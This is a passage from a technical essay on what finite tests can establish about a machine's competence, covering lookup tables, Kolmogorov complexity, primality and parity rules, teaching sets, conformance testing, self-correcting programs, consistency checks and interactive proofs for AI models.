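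He proposes another way to make the table. He would start with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, assuming that such a program is possible. The program stores facts about her life, including that her husband is called Herb. He would then replace the step that reads the judge's first remark with a separate branch for every possible remark. Because the remark is known within each branch, the program's reply can be worked out beforehand and written in. He would do the same for every later remark in the hour-long conversation. The program would then no longer need its store of facts, because "Herb" would already be written into every reply that uses the name, and what remained would be Block's table. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, make similar changes on a small scale when they write out the repeated steps of a loop one after another to make the program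 run faster.

McDermott considers turning an intelligent program into a memorised table through a series of steps, none of which changes any reply the program would give. He asks at which step the program would stop being intelligent, finds no plausible candidate, and concludes that nobody can rule out an intelligent table.

Block can answer that if intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, changes that preserve every reply could still destroy it, perhaps gradually. McDermott's way of building the table also looks uncomfortably like the one with the actors. To fill in the branches, someone has to compute Aunt Bertha's reaction to every possible conversation, and if the original program has a mind, that mind seems to do this work in advance. McDermott calls the transformations mindless, but they include running parts of the model. His argument is a reason to hesitate over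 Block's verdict, but not much reason to reverse it.

For testing, the programs partway through the transformation matter more than the finished table. They answer common openings from storage and work out the rest, and a real system may do the same. Block himself imagined a hybrid that combined a fairly small number of stored conversations with ELIZA's tricks. McDermott gives an example of how much storage one trick can save. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given, while a program that stores the name in a slot needs only one set. McDermott excludes such tricks from the argument because a program that uses them is no longer Block's exhaustive table. He warns that if "tricks" meant programming techniques in general, any program that passed the test could be described as a shortened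 table. Adding enough of these techniques may produce a good program, or a bad one that no longer resembles a table.

A machine can pass without a memorised table or any ability of its own. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so it can respond to any new question without storing replies. A tester has to either cut such a machine off from outside help or treat that help as part of the system, as with a language model that can search the web.

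Ruling out a table therefore still leaves many poor strategies possible. ELIZA can respond to remarks that its author never imagined, but it usually responds badly, so a random sample of new remarks would soon expose it. A short rule that rarely fails is much harder to detect, and no argument from size can rule it out because it needs hardly any storage.

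## How reliable a simple rule can be on a complex task

A short rule is almost always right on some tasks that look very complex and no better than chance on others, depending on what makes the task complex. Adding twenty ten-digit numbers is complex in the sense that it has an enormous number of possible inputs, yet the short method taught in school gives the right answer for every list.

### The shortest program that solves the task

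The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) gives the example of the digits 1234567891011…, which have no apparent statistical pattern, although a few lines of code can print them for ever. The equivalent for a task is the length of the shortest program that answers every possible input correctly, and by this measure addition is simple.

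The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program can include an interpreter for another language. No general method can compute this length, which is a more serious difficulty. Finding a program for a task gives an upper limit on the task's complexity, but there is no general way to show that a shorter program doesn't exist.

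If the shortest perfect program for a task is a million bits long, every shorter program gets at least one input wrong, so no simple rule is fully reliable. But a shorter program may get very few inputs wrong.

Suppose a bank has a billion accounts and has blocked 1,000 of them, chosen at random. A program that correctly classifies every account must contain the list of blocked accounts in some form, which for nearly all such lists takes about 21,400 bits. A program that always outputs "not blocked" would never stop a payment, but it misclassifies only one account in a million, so it passes a test of 1,000 random accounts 99.9% of the time.

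Now suppose the bank tosses a coin for each of 2^20 accounts (about a million) and blocks the account if the coin lands heads. The shortest perfect program is almost certainly about a million bits long. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of them is right about more than 52% of the accounts is below one in 10^60. A program that is right about 52% of the accounts would get all twenty accounts in a random sample right about once in half a million tries.

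Both tasks have high Kolmogorov complexity, but a high score is easy to get with a simple rule on one and practically impossible on the other. A tester needs to know how quickly the failure rate falls as the rule gets longer.

### Difficulty within a tolerance

In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) started from the idea that an environment is easy if many simple policies do well in it, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. He therefore measured an environment's difficulty by the complexity of its successful policies. He argued that the complexity of the environment itself is a poor guide to difficulty, because a very simple policy can earn high rewards in some very complex environments.

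A later note, *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, adds a tolerance. A policy is acceptable if its results fall within the tolerance, and the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find and verify an acceptable policy. The note assumes a search that tries all programs but gives shorter ones more time. This search takes roughly 2^L × s steps to reach a program of L bits that runs for s steps, so the difficulty is about L + log₂ s, leaving aside the steps needed for verification.

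Hernández-Orallo says that difficulty makes no sense without a tolerance. For the blocked accounts, the difficulty is at least about 21,400 bits if the bank tolerates no errors, but only the few bits it takes to print "not blocked" if the bank tolerates one error in a million. Between these extremes, each blocked account that a program stores takes about 21 bits and lowers the failure rate by one in a billion.

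His running example comes from animal psychology. Talon, a bottlenose dolphin in Florida, saw two boards with different numbers of dots and earned a reward for choosing the one with fewer. The size of the dots is not supposed to matter, but a rule of choosing the board with less ink would presumably still be right much of the time, since more dots usually cover more area. That rule might be acceptable if we can tolerate one error in five, but not if we can tolerate only one in a hundred.

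The difficulty of a task also differs from the difficulty of a test. Hernández-Orallo points out that a single item or a small fixed set of items has no interesting difficulty, because a policy can store the answers. If a test gives feedback as it goes along, a general policy such as "learn from the examples" may even be shorter than one written for the task.

### Rules for recognising primes

Primality is a good test case because mathematicians know exactly where some simple rules fail. A whole number above 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and *composite* otherwise. A program of a few lines can decide this perfectly by trying every possible divisor up to the number's square root. For a 100-digit number, that may take 10^50 divisions, or more than 10^33 years at a billion per second. Primality is therefore simple if only the length of the program counts, but this program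 is too slow to use on large numbers, which is one reason to include running time in a measure of difficulty.

A program that calls every number composite is right 99.6% of the time on random 100-digit numbers, because only about one in 230 is prime. It has about a 65% chance of passing a test of 100 such numbers and a 27% chance of passing a test of 299, which would certify that its failure rate is below 1%. The certificate would be true, even though the program misclassifies every prime. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, it would fail at the first prime.

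A rule based on Fermat's little theorem is far better. If n is an odd prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. The base-2 Fermat rule classifies an odd number as prime if it passes this check and as composite if it doesn't, with 2 handled separately. A computer can apply it to a 100-digit number almost instantly. The rule never rejects a prime, but it accepts some composites, known as *pseudoprimes*.

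Pomerance, Selfridge and Wagstaff (1980), in *The pseudoprimes to 25·10^9*, found every base-2 pseudoprime up to 25 billion. There are 21,853, according to the entry *21853* (2001) on PrimePages, a reference site about primes. That is about one number in 1.14 million, so a test of 1,000 random numbers misses all of them 99.9% of the time. A tester would need about 3.4 million random numbers for a 95% chance of including a pseudoprime.

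Balancing the test so that half the items are primes doesn't help this time, because the rule gets every prime right and only about one composite in 1.09 million wrong. The errors matter more to someone who uses the rule to search for primes. There are about 1.09 billion primes below 25 billion, so roughly one in 50,000 of the numbers the rule accepts is composite.

Yet the number 341 alone exposes the Fermat rule. It is composite (11 × 31), but it passes the rule's test for primes because 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. This is because 2^10 is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1, and so does its 34th power, 2^340. A tester who suspects that a machine uses the rule can check by asking about 341, but testing numbers at random will probably never reveal it.

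Adding more bases doesn't remove every error. *Carmichael numbers*, such as 561, are composites that pass the Fermat test for every base that shares no factor with them. The Miller–Rabin test uses a stricter check, which every odd composite above 9 fails for at least three quarters of the possible bases. If the machine picks 20 bases at random, it will wrongly accept any given composite with probability below one in a trillion. This guarantee is much stronger than a low average failure rate because it holds for every input. It comes from a proof about the rule, and no amount of black-box testing could supply it.

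Some short rules may be wrong about certain numbers, but no tester can currently show this because nobody knows of a counterexample like 341. Pomerance and colleagues offered $30 for a composite number that passes both the stricter base-2 check and a Lucas test, which uses sequences related to the Fibonacci numbers. Chen and Greene reported in *Some Comments on Baillie-PSW Pseudoprimes* (2001) that nobody knew of one, even with the plain Fermat rule in place of the stricter check. A related $620 prize is for a composite number that passes the Fermat rule and a Fibonacci test. Shallue and Webster confirmed in *Fast tabulation of challenge pseudoprimes* that no number up to 2^80 with two or three prime factors qualifies.

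### Where simple rules are no better than guessing

The *parity* of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and even otherwise. Håstad (2014), in *On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits*, proved that a whole class of simple machines can hardly beat guessing on it. The machines are circuits with d layers and S gates, where each gate computes the AND or the OR of any number of inputs. The *correlation* of a circuit with parity is the share of strings it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. For strings of n bits, this is at most

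2^(−Ω(n/(log S)^(d−1)))

where Ω means "at least some fixed positive constant times". If that constant were 1, a circuit with three layers and a million gates would beat guessing on 40,000-bit strings by less than one part in 10^30.

The method goes back to Håstad's earlier *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*. It fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 1 among its inputs settles an OR gate, and a single 0 settles an AND gate, so the circuit becomes much simpler. With high probability, two neighbouring layers can then swap their ANDs and ORs, so one of them can merge with the next layer. Repeating this removes the layers one at a time. But parity doesn't get simpler in the same way, because it still depends on every bit that remains free.

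Twenty correct answers on random strings therefore practically rule out a small, shallow circuit, which has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. They don't rule out a short program, because Håstad's theorem covers only machines that answer in a few parallel steps. A program of a few lines can compute parity perfectly by reading the bits one by one and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1.

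Artificial neurons are closer to threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total passes a limit. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan (2015), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits*, proved that parity is also hard on average for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, but only if the number of wires grows at most slightly faster than the number of inputs. A two-layer circuit with about n² wires can compute the parity of n inputs exactly. For each k from 1 to n, one gate in the first layer outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones. The final gate adds these outputs with alternating signs.

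Addition resembles parity in that every digit matters. A machine that ignores any one of the 200 digits in a list can add at most one list in ten correctly, because each value of that digit gives a different total. Tests on random lists quickly expose such a machine. The program that counts repeated numbers only once takes much longer to catch, because it reads every digit and fails only when a number repeats, which is rare.

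### Broad competence and complexity

A general-purpose system may need to be complex even if each of its many tasks has a simple solution. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies programs that predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits before it. He counts a program as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, and he allows unlimited time, memory and data.

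A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however long and random the beginning. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. To prove this, Legg takes any predictor and writes a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the resulting sequence, yet the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Otherwise, the sequence it gets wrong would also have a complexity of at most n.

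Legg also proves that some individual sequences require a predictor about as complex as the sequence. However, his results don't bound how often a simple predictor fails in use, because the sequence that defeats it is constructed for that purpose and may never come up in a random test or in practice. No finite test can establish that a predictor has learned a sequence in Legg's sense, because the predictor may still make a mistake after the test ends.

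*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue goals. It considers an environment with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions.

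A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* n is the length of the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

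A tester can then recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. One goal might be to take action a in state s a hundred times and either reach s′ at most 30 times or reach it more than 30 times. The agent has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first move. Repeating the offer with other thresholds shows where the agent switches from one side to the other, and the switching point gives an estimate of P. If the agent satisfies the assumption, the error in the estimate is at most

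√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. Reducing the error bound tenfold requires about a hundred times the depth. At depth 51, an agent with only half the best possible success rate still gives an error of at most 0.14. At depth 1 there is no useful bound, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without encoding anything about the transition probabilities.

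The bound is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in 1,000, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times that probability. The agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the assumption.

The theorem limits how simple a competent agent can be. The procedure for recovering the probabilities is a short, fixed program that, together with the agent's program, can print an approximate description of the environment. The agent's program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest such description. This rules out a simple agent in a complex environment, but not in one that follows simple rules. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A complete lookup table of goals and actions, for example, would also encode the model.

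### Whether a test can establish the premise

The theorem is hard for a tester to use because it assumes broad competence, which is what a small test was supposed to establish. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. The proof needs only a small fraction of them. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, puts the number needed on the order of the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is still about 100,000 goals.

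Cifuentes makes the premise easier to meet. He extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the environment. For agents that don't act at random, he shows that goals with two alternative sequences are enough, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. But the agent still has to be competent on every goal of that kind, and passing any finite number of randomly chosen tests can't guarantee that.

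The premise is false for most agents when goals are deep enough. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider suboptimal agents that never act at random and base each action only on the goal and the current state. They prove that, for any δ below 1, such an agent will exceed the limit on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose instead certifying an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n when δ is small. However, their algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so the tester must already know it. This is feasible in a simulation but often not outside one.

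In practice, it may be possible to recover a model from a less competent agent than the theorem assumes. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth they tried, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the recovered probabilities. These were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

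Nayebi proves a version that starts from average performance. A tester can check this premise by drawing goals at random if the best achievable success rate for each goal is known. But the conclusion is then also about an average. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and an average error of 0.01 across them is compatible with an agent that is completely wrong about ten of the 100 state-action pairs and exactly right about the rest. As Nayebi says, no theorem can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

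All these proofs also need an agent that takes an explicit goal as input. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the model is recovered by varying this input, and considers agents that have to infer their task from experience. A tester can't simply offer such an agent one bet after another.

### When a high score excludes a simple rule

A tester may want to show that a machine isn't following any rule in some simple class, such as all programs under 1,000 bits that answer within a second. Let ε be the lowest failure rate of any rule in the class on the inputs from which the tester draws. If the machine passes more than about 3/ε fresh random items without a failure, the tester can reject the whole class with 95% confidence, however many rules it contains. With fewer items, even a perfect score can't exclude the best rule at that confidence.

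| Task | Simple rule | Failure rate on random items | Items needed for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of long strings | Any small, shallow circuit | Almost 50% | 5 |
| Primality of 100-digit numbers | Always answer "composite" | 0.44% | About 690 |
| Blocked accounts, 1,000 in a billion | Always answer "not blocked" | One in a million | About 3 million |
| Primality below 25 billion | Base-2 Fermat rule | One in 1.14 million | About 3.4 million |
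| Adding twenty ten-digit numbers | Count repeated numbers once | One in 53 million | About 158 million |

If a short program solves the task perfectly, ε is zero and no score can exclude a simple rule. The tester has no need to exclude one, since a machine that runs that program is competent. The difficulty arises when ε is small but not zero, because a simple rule can then pass a long test and still fail on a recognisable kind of input.

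For most practical tasks, nobody knows ε. Håstad calls it a "holy grail" of complexity theory to prove absolute limits for concrete problems on realistic kinds of computer. Nobody has proved such a limit for translating contracts or diagnosing rashes. A near-perfect score on random cases still bounds the failure rate on similar cases, but it doesn't show that the task needed a complicated strategy.

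A tester can sometimes raise ε by changing how the items are drawn. Drawing primes and composites in equal numbers raises the failure rate of "always composite" from 0.44% to 50%, but it doesn't help catch the Fermat rule. To catch that rule with a small test, a tester has to choose items such as 341, which requires some idea of how the machine might go wrong.

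## When a few chosen tests settle a whole function

Suppose a tester knows that a machine runs either the base-2 Fermat rule or a correct test for primes. The tester can then work out how the machine treats every number by asking it whether 341 is prime. One question is enough only because the tester has already excluded everything else the machine might be doing. The set of behaviours that a tester still treats as possible is the *hypothesis class*, and it largely determines how many tests are enough.

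In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) imagine a teacher who knows the right function and shows a learner examples of it until no other function in the class fits them all. They call such a list of examples a teaching sequence, while later work, including *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023), calls it a *teaching set*. A tester is in the teacher's position, and wants a list of items that includes at least one error for every wrong function in the class. If the function a machine computes is in the class, passing every item proves that it is the right one, so the only remaining doubt is whether the class includes it.

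A machine might have to answer "yes" to every number from 400 to 1,000 and "no" to every number from 1 to 399. If the tester knows that the machine uses some cut-off, two tests are enough, because only one cut-off gives "no" at 399 and "yes" at 400. A machine that wrongly starts saying "yes" at 401 fails only on 400, so a tester picking numbers at random would need 2,995 draws for a 95% chance of catching the mistake. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses the same problem to compare ways of learning. After n random examples, a learner's error is around 1/n. The error falls to about 1/2^n if the learner can choose each question to halve the remaining range, and to zero after just two examples if a teacher chooses them.

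The same idea works with several measurements at once. If a lender approves applicants whose age, income and other details each lie within a fixed range, the approved cases form a box. Goldman and Kearns show that a box in d dimensions needs at most 2 + 2d tests. Two opposite corners should get a "yes", and a point just outside each of the 2d faces should get a "no". With ten measurements, that is at most 22 tests.

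A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 tests, because two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points. Without a limit on the degree, no number of tests is enough. A machine that should compute x², and is right at 1, 2 and 3, might be computing x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), which gives 22 at 4 instead of 16. The tester can do without a limit on the degree if every coefficient is known to be a non-negative whole number. The values at 1 and 2 are then enough to identify x². A value of 1 at x = 1 means that the coefficients add up to 1, so the polynomial is a single power of x, and only x² equals 4 at x = 2.

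Random tests also work well on polynomials. If the right polynomial and the machine's wrong one both have degree 10 or less, they agree on at most ten of the numbers from 1 to a billion. A test on one random number from that range therefore has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of missing the fault. For the cut-off, the tester has to choose the items, because a wrong cut-off can agree with the right one on 999 numbers out of 1,000.

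### When every input needs a test

A tester who assumes nothing about a yes-no function of 20 bits must test all 1,048,576 inputs, because any untested input could have either answer. A much smaller set of possible functions can require just as many tests. Suppose a machine should always answer "no", and its only possible fault is answering "yes" on a single input. Each "no" rules out only one faulty function, so the tester still has to check every input to confirm that the machine is correct.

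| What the tester treats as possible | Number of candidates | Tests needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A cut-off in the numbers 1 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 2 |
| The parity of some subset of 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| "No" to every 20-bit input, with at most one exception | 1,048,577 | 1,048,576 |
| Any yes-no function of 20 bits | 2^1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The two middle classes are almost the same size, but the parity functions need only 20 tests, while the class containing "always no" needs more than a million. Any two parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so each well-chosen test excludes half of the remaining candidates. "Always no" differs from each of its rivals on only one input, so confirming it requires testing every input. Goldman and Kearns prove that the class becomes easy if "always no" is removed, because one test, on the input where the answer is "yes", identifies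 any other member. Anyone who wants to show that a system will never do some forbidden thing likewise has to test every input, unless they can rule out isolated exceptions on other grounds.

For the adding machine, a tester might know that the only possible faults are counting repeated numbers once and reading one of the 200 digits as zero. A list with 1,111,111,111 in all twenty places exposes every one of these 201 faults, while random lists would take about 158 million tries to catch the dropped repeats. If the machine could be wrong about any one list, the tester would have to check all 10^200. (A keystone set is a teaching set for a class made up of human misunderstandings.)

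Finding the smallest teaching set can be hard even when the class is known. Goldman and Kearns show that it amounts to the set-cover problem, in which each test covers the wrong candidates it rules out and the goal is to cover them all with as few tests as possible. No known method solves this quickly in every case. Repeatedly picking the test that rules out the most remaining wrong candidates gives a set larger than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor, which is usually good enough.

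### Machines with hidden states

A *finite-state machine* is the simplest model of a system whose response to an input depends on what came before it. It has a fixed list of internal states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. For example, a vending machine that has taken one coin is in a different state from one that has taken none. In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an outsider can learn about such a machine by giving it inputs and observing its outputs. He proved that for any finite experiment, some different machine would have given the same responses, so the tester must always assume something about the machine that the experiment can't establish.

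The usual assumption is a limit on the number of states. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 described a way to check a machine against a specification with n states if the machine has at most n + e states. The tester drives the machine to each state in the specification and enters every possible sequence of up to e + 1 further inputs. The tester follows each of these with a few sequences that tell the specification's states apart, trying each one in a separate run and resetting the machine between runs. If every output matches, the machine behaves as specified on all input sequences, however long.

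This *conformance testing* gives a guarantee about infinitely many inputs from a finite test, but the number of test sequences needed rises steeply with e, the number of extra states allowed for. For a specification with ten states and ten buttons, the tester needs up to about 1,000 sequences if e is 0, up to 10,000 if e is 1, and about 100 million if e is 5. The number rises so steeply because extra states can track progress through a secret code. For example, a vending machine needs only five extra states to give away a free drink after one secret sequence of six presses, and the tester has to try all million six-press sequences to rule out such a code.

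In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit with machines that accept up to 200 different inputs. They could include at most two arbitrary inputs after reaching a known state. With 200 inputs to choose from, there are 40,000 possible sequences of two from each state and eight million sequences of three.

Their study concerns *black-box checking*, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed in 1999 as a faster way to find faults. A program sends inputs to the machine and builds a provisional model of its states. A second program searches the model for behaviour that breaks the specification. If it finds some, it tries the inputs that led to it on the real machine. If the machine also breaks the specification, the fault is real. Otherwise the model is wrong, and the result helps to correct it. Most users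 of these tools check the specification only once they have a full model.

Pellen and colleagues compared the two approaches on 77 models of real systems, including Bluetooth devices, secure-connection software and industrial controllers. Where the tools could learn the full model, checking every provisional model found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries. In a set of thirty industrial controllers, it found 94% of the violations, even though the tools couldn't always learn the full model. For one controller with 3,966 states, provisional models averaging 29 states exposed all five of the rules it broke.

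They also compared black-box checking with tests generated from the specification alone, on 27 known violations. Black-box checking found all 27 in each of fifty repetitions. The other method was allowed ten times as many tests, but it found only 19 of the violations at least once and only seven every time.

These figures measure how quickly the method finds faults, and they don't certify the machines where it found none. Pellen and colleagues could count the missed violations because they simulated each machine from a model that earlier researchers had learned. For most of the machines, they also used that known model to stop once the provisional model was correct. A tester with a real black box can't tell when that happens. Pellen and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure of a learned model without strong and usually unrealistic assumptions, such as a limit on the number of states.

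Such a limit would be useless for a language model, whose response can depend on everything in the conversation so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, allowing for one more hidden step multiplies the number of tests by 50,000.

### Testing without an answer key

A tester who compares outputs with the right answers needs a source for those answers. Writing a second program to supply them is risky because both programs may contain the same common mistake, as Warmbrand (2003) points out in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994) found a way to check some programs by comparing each program's answers with one another, in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*.

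The simplest case is a function f that takes a string of bits and returns one bit. It is *linear* if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, where addition works bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. These are the parity functions in the table above. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether the equation holds.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if f differs from every linear function on at least a share δ of inputs, then checking whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for random x and y fails with probability at least δ/2 or 2/9, whichever is smaller. A sharper analysis raises this bound to δ. So if 299 random checks all succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that f agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of inputs, even without knowing the right answer for any input.

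The proof defines g(x) as the most common value of f(y) + f(x − y) over all strings y. If random checks fail less than 2/9 of the time, then for every x, more than two thirds of the strings y give the same value, which implies that g is exactly linear. The functions f and g can't differ often, because wherever they do, at least half of the checks fail.

Other kinds of arithmetic give weaker results. For example, one function rounds each number from 0 to 8 to the nearest multiple of three, counting in a circle so that 8 rounds to 0. It differs from every linear function on two thirds of its inputs, but it fails only 2/9 of the checks.

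The equation also doesn't identify the function, since a program that always outputs 0 passes every check (0 + 0 = 0). Another test has to determine which linear function the program computes. For the remainder of x after division by R, Warmbrand's guide adds a "neighbour" test, which checks that raising x by 1 raises the remainder by 1, or takes it from R − 1 back to 0. A program that always outputs 0 fails this test immediately.

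### Repairing the program

A program that passes may still be wrong on 1% of inputs, and those could be the ones a user cares about. Running it again on the same input doesn't help if it always gives the same wrong answer. But the user can get f(x) by picking a random y, running the program on y and x − y, and adding the results. Each of these two inputs on its own is uniformly random, so each answer is wrong with probability 1%, and their sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. This holds for every x, including those on which the program always fails.

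Repeating this with eleven random shifts and taking the majority answer gives a wrong result only if at least six of the eleven are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 in 10^8. This procedure uses 22 calls to the program to turn an average failure rate of 1% into a guarantee for each individual input.

The certificate covers the program together with the procedure that splits the input and takes the vote. The program still gives wrong answers on the same 1% of inputs when it is called directly.

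Integer multiplication works in a similar way. Warmbrand's version splits each of the two numbers into two random parts and uses the program to compute the four products. If the program is wrong on at most one pair in 16, all four products are right at least three quarters of the time, and taking the majority answer from about 166 repetitions brings the chance of error below one in a million. The matching self-test accepts programs that fail on up to one pair in 864 and rejects those that fail on at least one in 16, with no guarantee for programs in between.

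The same method would even correct the errors of the adding machine that counts repeated numbers only once. The accounts office could take its list with twelve equal rents and subtract a different random ten-digit number from each entry, adding ten billion wherever the result is negative. This gives a list of random numbers and a list of differences, neither of which is likely to contain a repeat. The machine totals each list, and the office adds the two totals and subtracts ten billion for each entry it had to adjust. The result is wrong at most once in 26 million tries, whatever the original list. Adding up the list by hand would still be quicker, because self-correction is worthwhile only when splitting the input is much easier than computing the function, as with multiplying large matrices or raising numbers to high powers.

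Few of the tasks that people give to AI models have this structure, which requires that the user can turn any input into random ones and combine the answers with little computation. A language model that multiplied 95% of random twenty-digit numbers correctly could become almost perfect this way, though a calculator would use less computation. But if the model were good at the small numbers people usually ask about and bad at random twenty-digit ones, splitting the small numbers into random ones would make it less accurate. Other inputs, such as contracts, can't be split into random ones at all. Users can reword a question several times and take the majority answer, but a hard question stays hard when reworded, so the model may make the same mistake each time.

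### Consistent answers that may all be wrong

Weaker relations between answers are much more common. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup has to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules like this to test models on questions where nobody knows the right answer. Each rule relates the right answers for several inputs, so when a model's answers break it, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can say which.

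Fluri and colleagues applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating, because the game is the same. They compared the ratings for 200,000 such positions, and in 0.09% of them, or about 180, the ratings differed by more than 0.5. At least one rating of each of these positions must therefore be off by more than 0.25. In one game between masters, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after the move it had recommended.

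Eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Evolving positions to make the ratings disagree uncovered up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so the failure rate on random positions is a poor guide to how many failures a determined tester could find.

Language models of the time did worse. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 forecast sports records that got worse from one year to the next, which is impossible for a record. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

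Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that a model is right, although failing one proves that it has made an error. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all the checks that Fluri and colleagues used. The program that always outputs 0 passes the linearity test for the same reason, but a few more tests are enough to identify the right function in that case. A few more consistency checks would not identify the right way to rate chess positions, because far too many ways of rating them are consistent. Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding faults in models that outperform their testers, but they are a poor basis for certifying those models.

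### Certifying one answer at a time

A user can sometimes avoid the question of whether a system is competent by checking each answer. Suppose a model gives 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The user can check that 18 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the model can also provide the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. The user can then be sure of the answer without knowing anything about the model.

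An *interactive proof* extends this to a conversation. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Soundness must hold whatever strategy the prover uses, so the user needn't assume anything about the hypothesis class.

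Amit and colleagues applied this to learned systems with *self-proving models*. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes them, the developers write a fixed verifier by hand, and it queries the trained model about each answer during use. The model may still fail to find an answer or to prove a correct one. A tester can estimate the average rate of these failures by random sampling. But the user can discard any answer that lacks an accepted proof, so such a failure wastes time but doesn't cause a mistake.

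Machine-checked mathematics works the same way without the conversation. The model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small, well-understood program checks every step. A proof that passes certifies the theorem only as formally stated, so someone still has to check that the statement means what the user intended. It also doesn't show whether the model will prove the next one.

One can also prove claims about a model as a whole. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) credits Goldwasser and colleagues with protocols for showing that a learned model is probably approximately correct, meaning that its error on a stated distribution is very likely to be close to the lowest error of any rule in a stated class. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) develops proofs of statistical claims about a model, which the model's owner can produce without training the model to act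 as the prover. Such a proof could make a published score easier to trust, but the claim would still be about an average.

All of these methods depend on the verifier. Classical theory assumes that it performs every check perfectly, while *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* considers people, who make mistakes when they review a model's answers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* instead trains the verifier, since hand-written ones exist for few tasks. But a trained verifier is another learned system, whose competence also needs certifying. These methods work best where checking an answer is much easier than producing one and someone can write the check down. This is true of much of mathematics, some programming, and very little of medicine or law.

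### A claimed limit on verification

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no verifier can certify every compliant case once the cases' Kolmogorov complexity passes some bound. Each case is a string containing the input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. A verifier is a fixed set of rules for proving that outputs comply with their policies, and it never proves a false statement.

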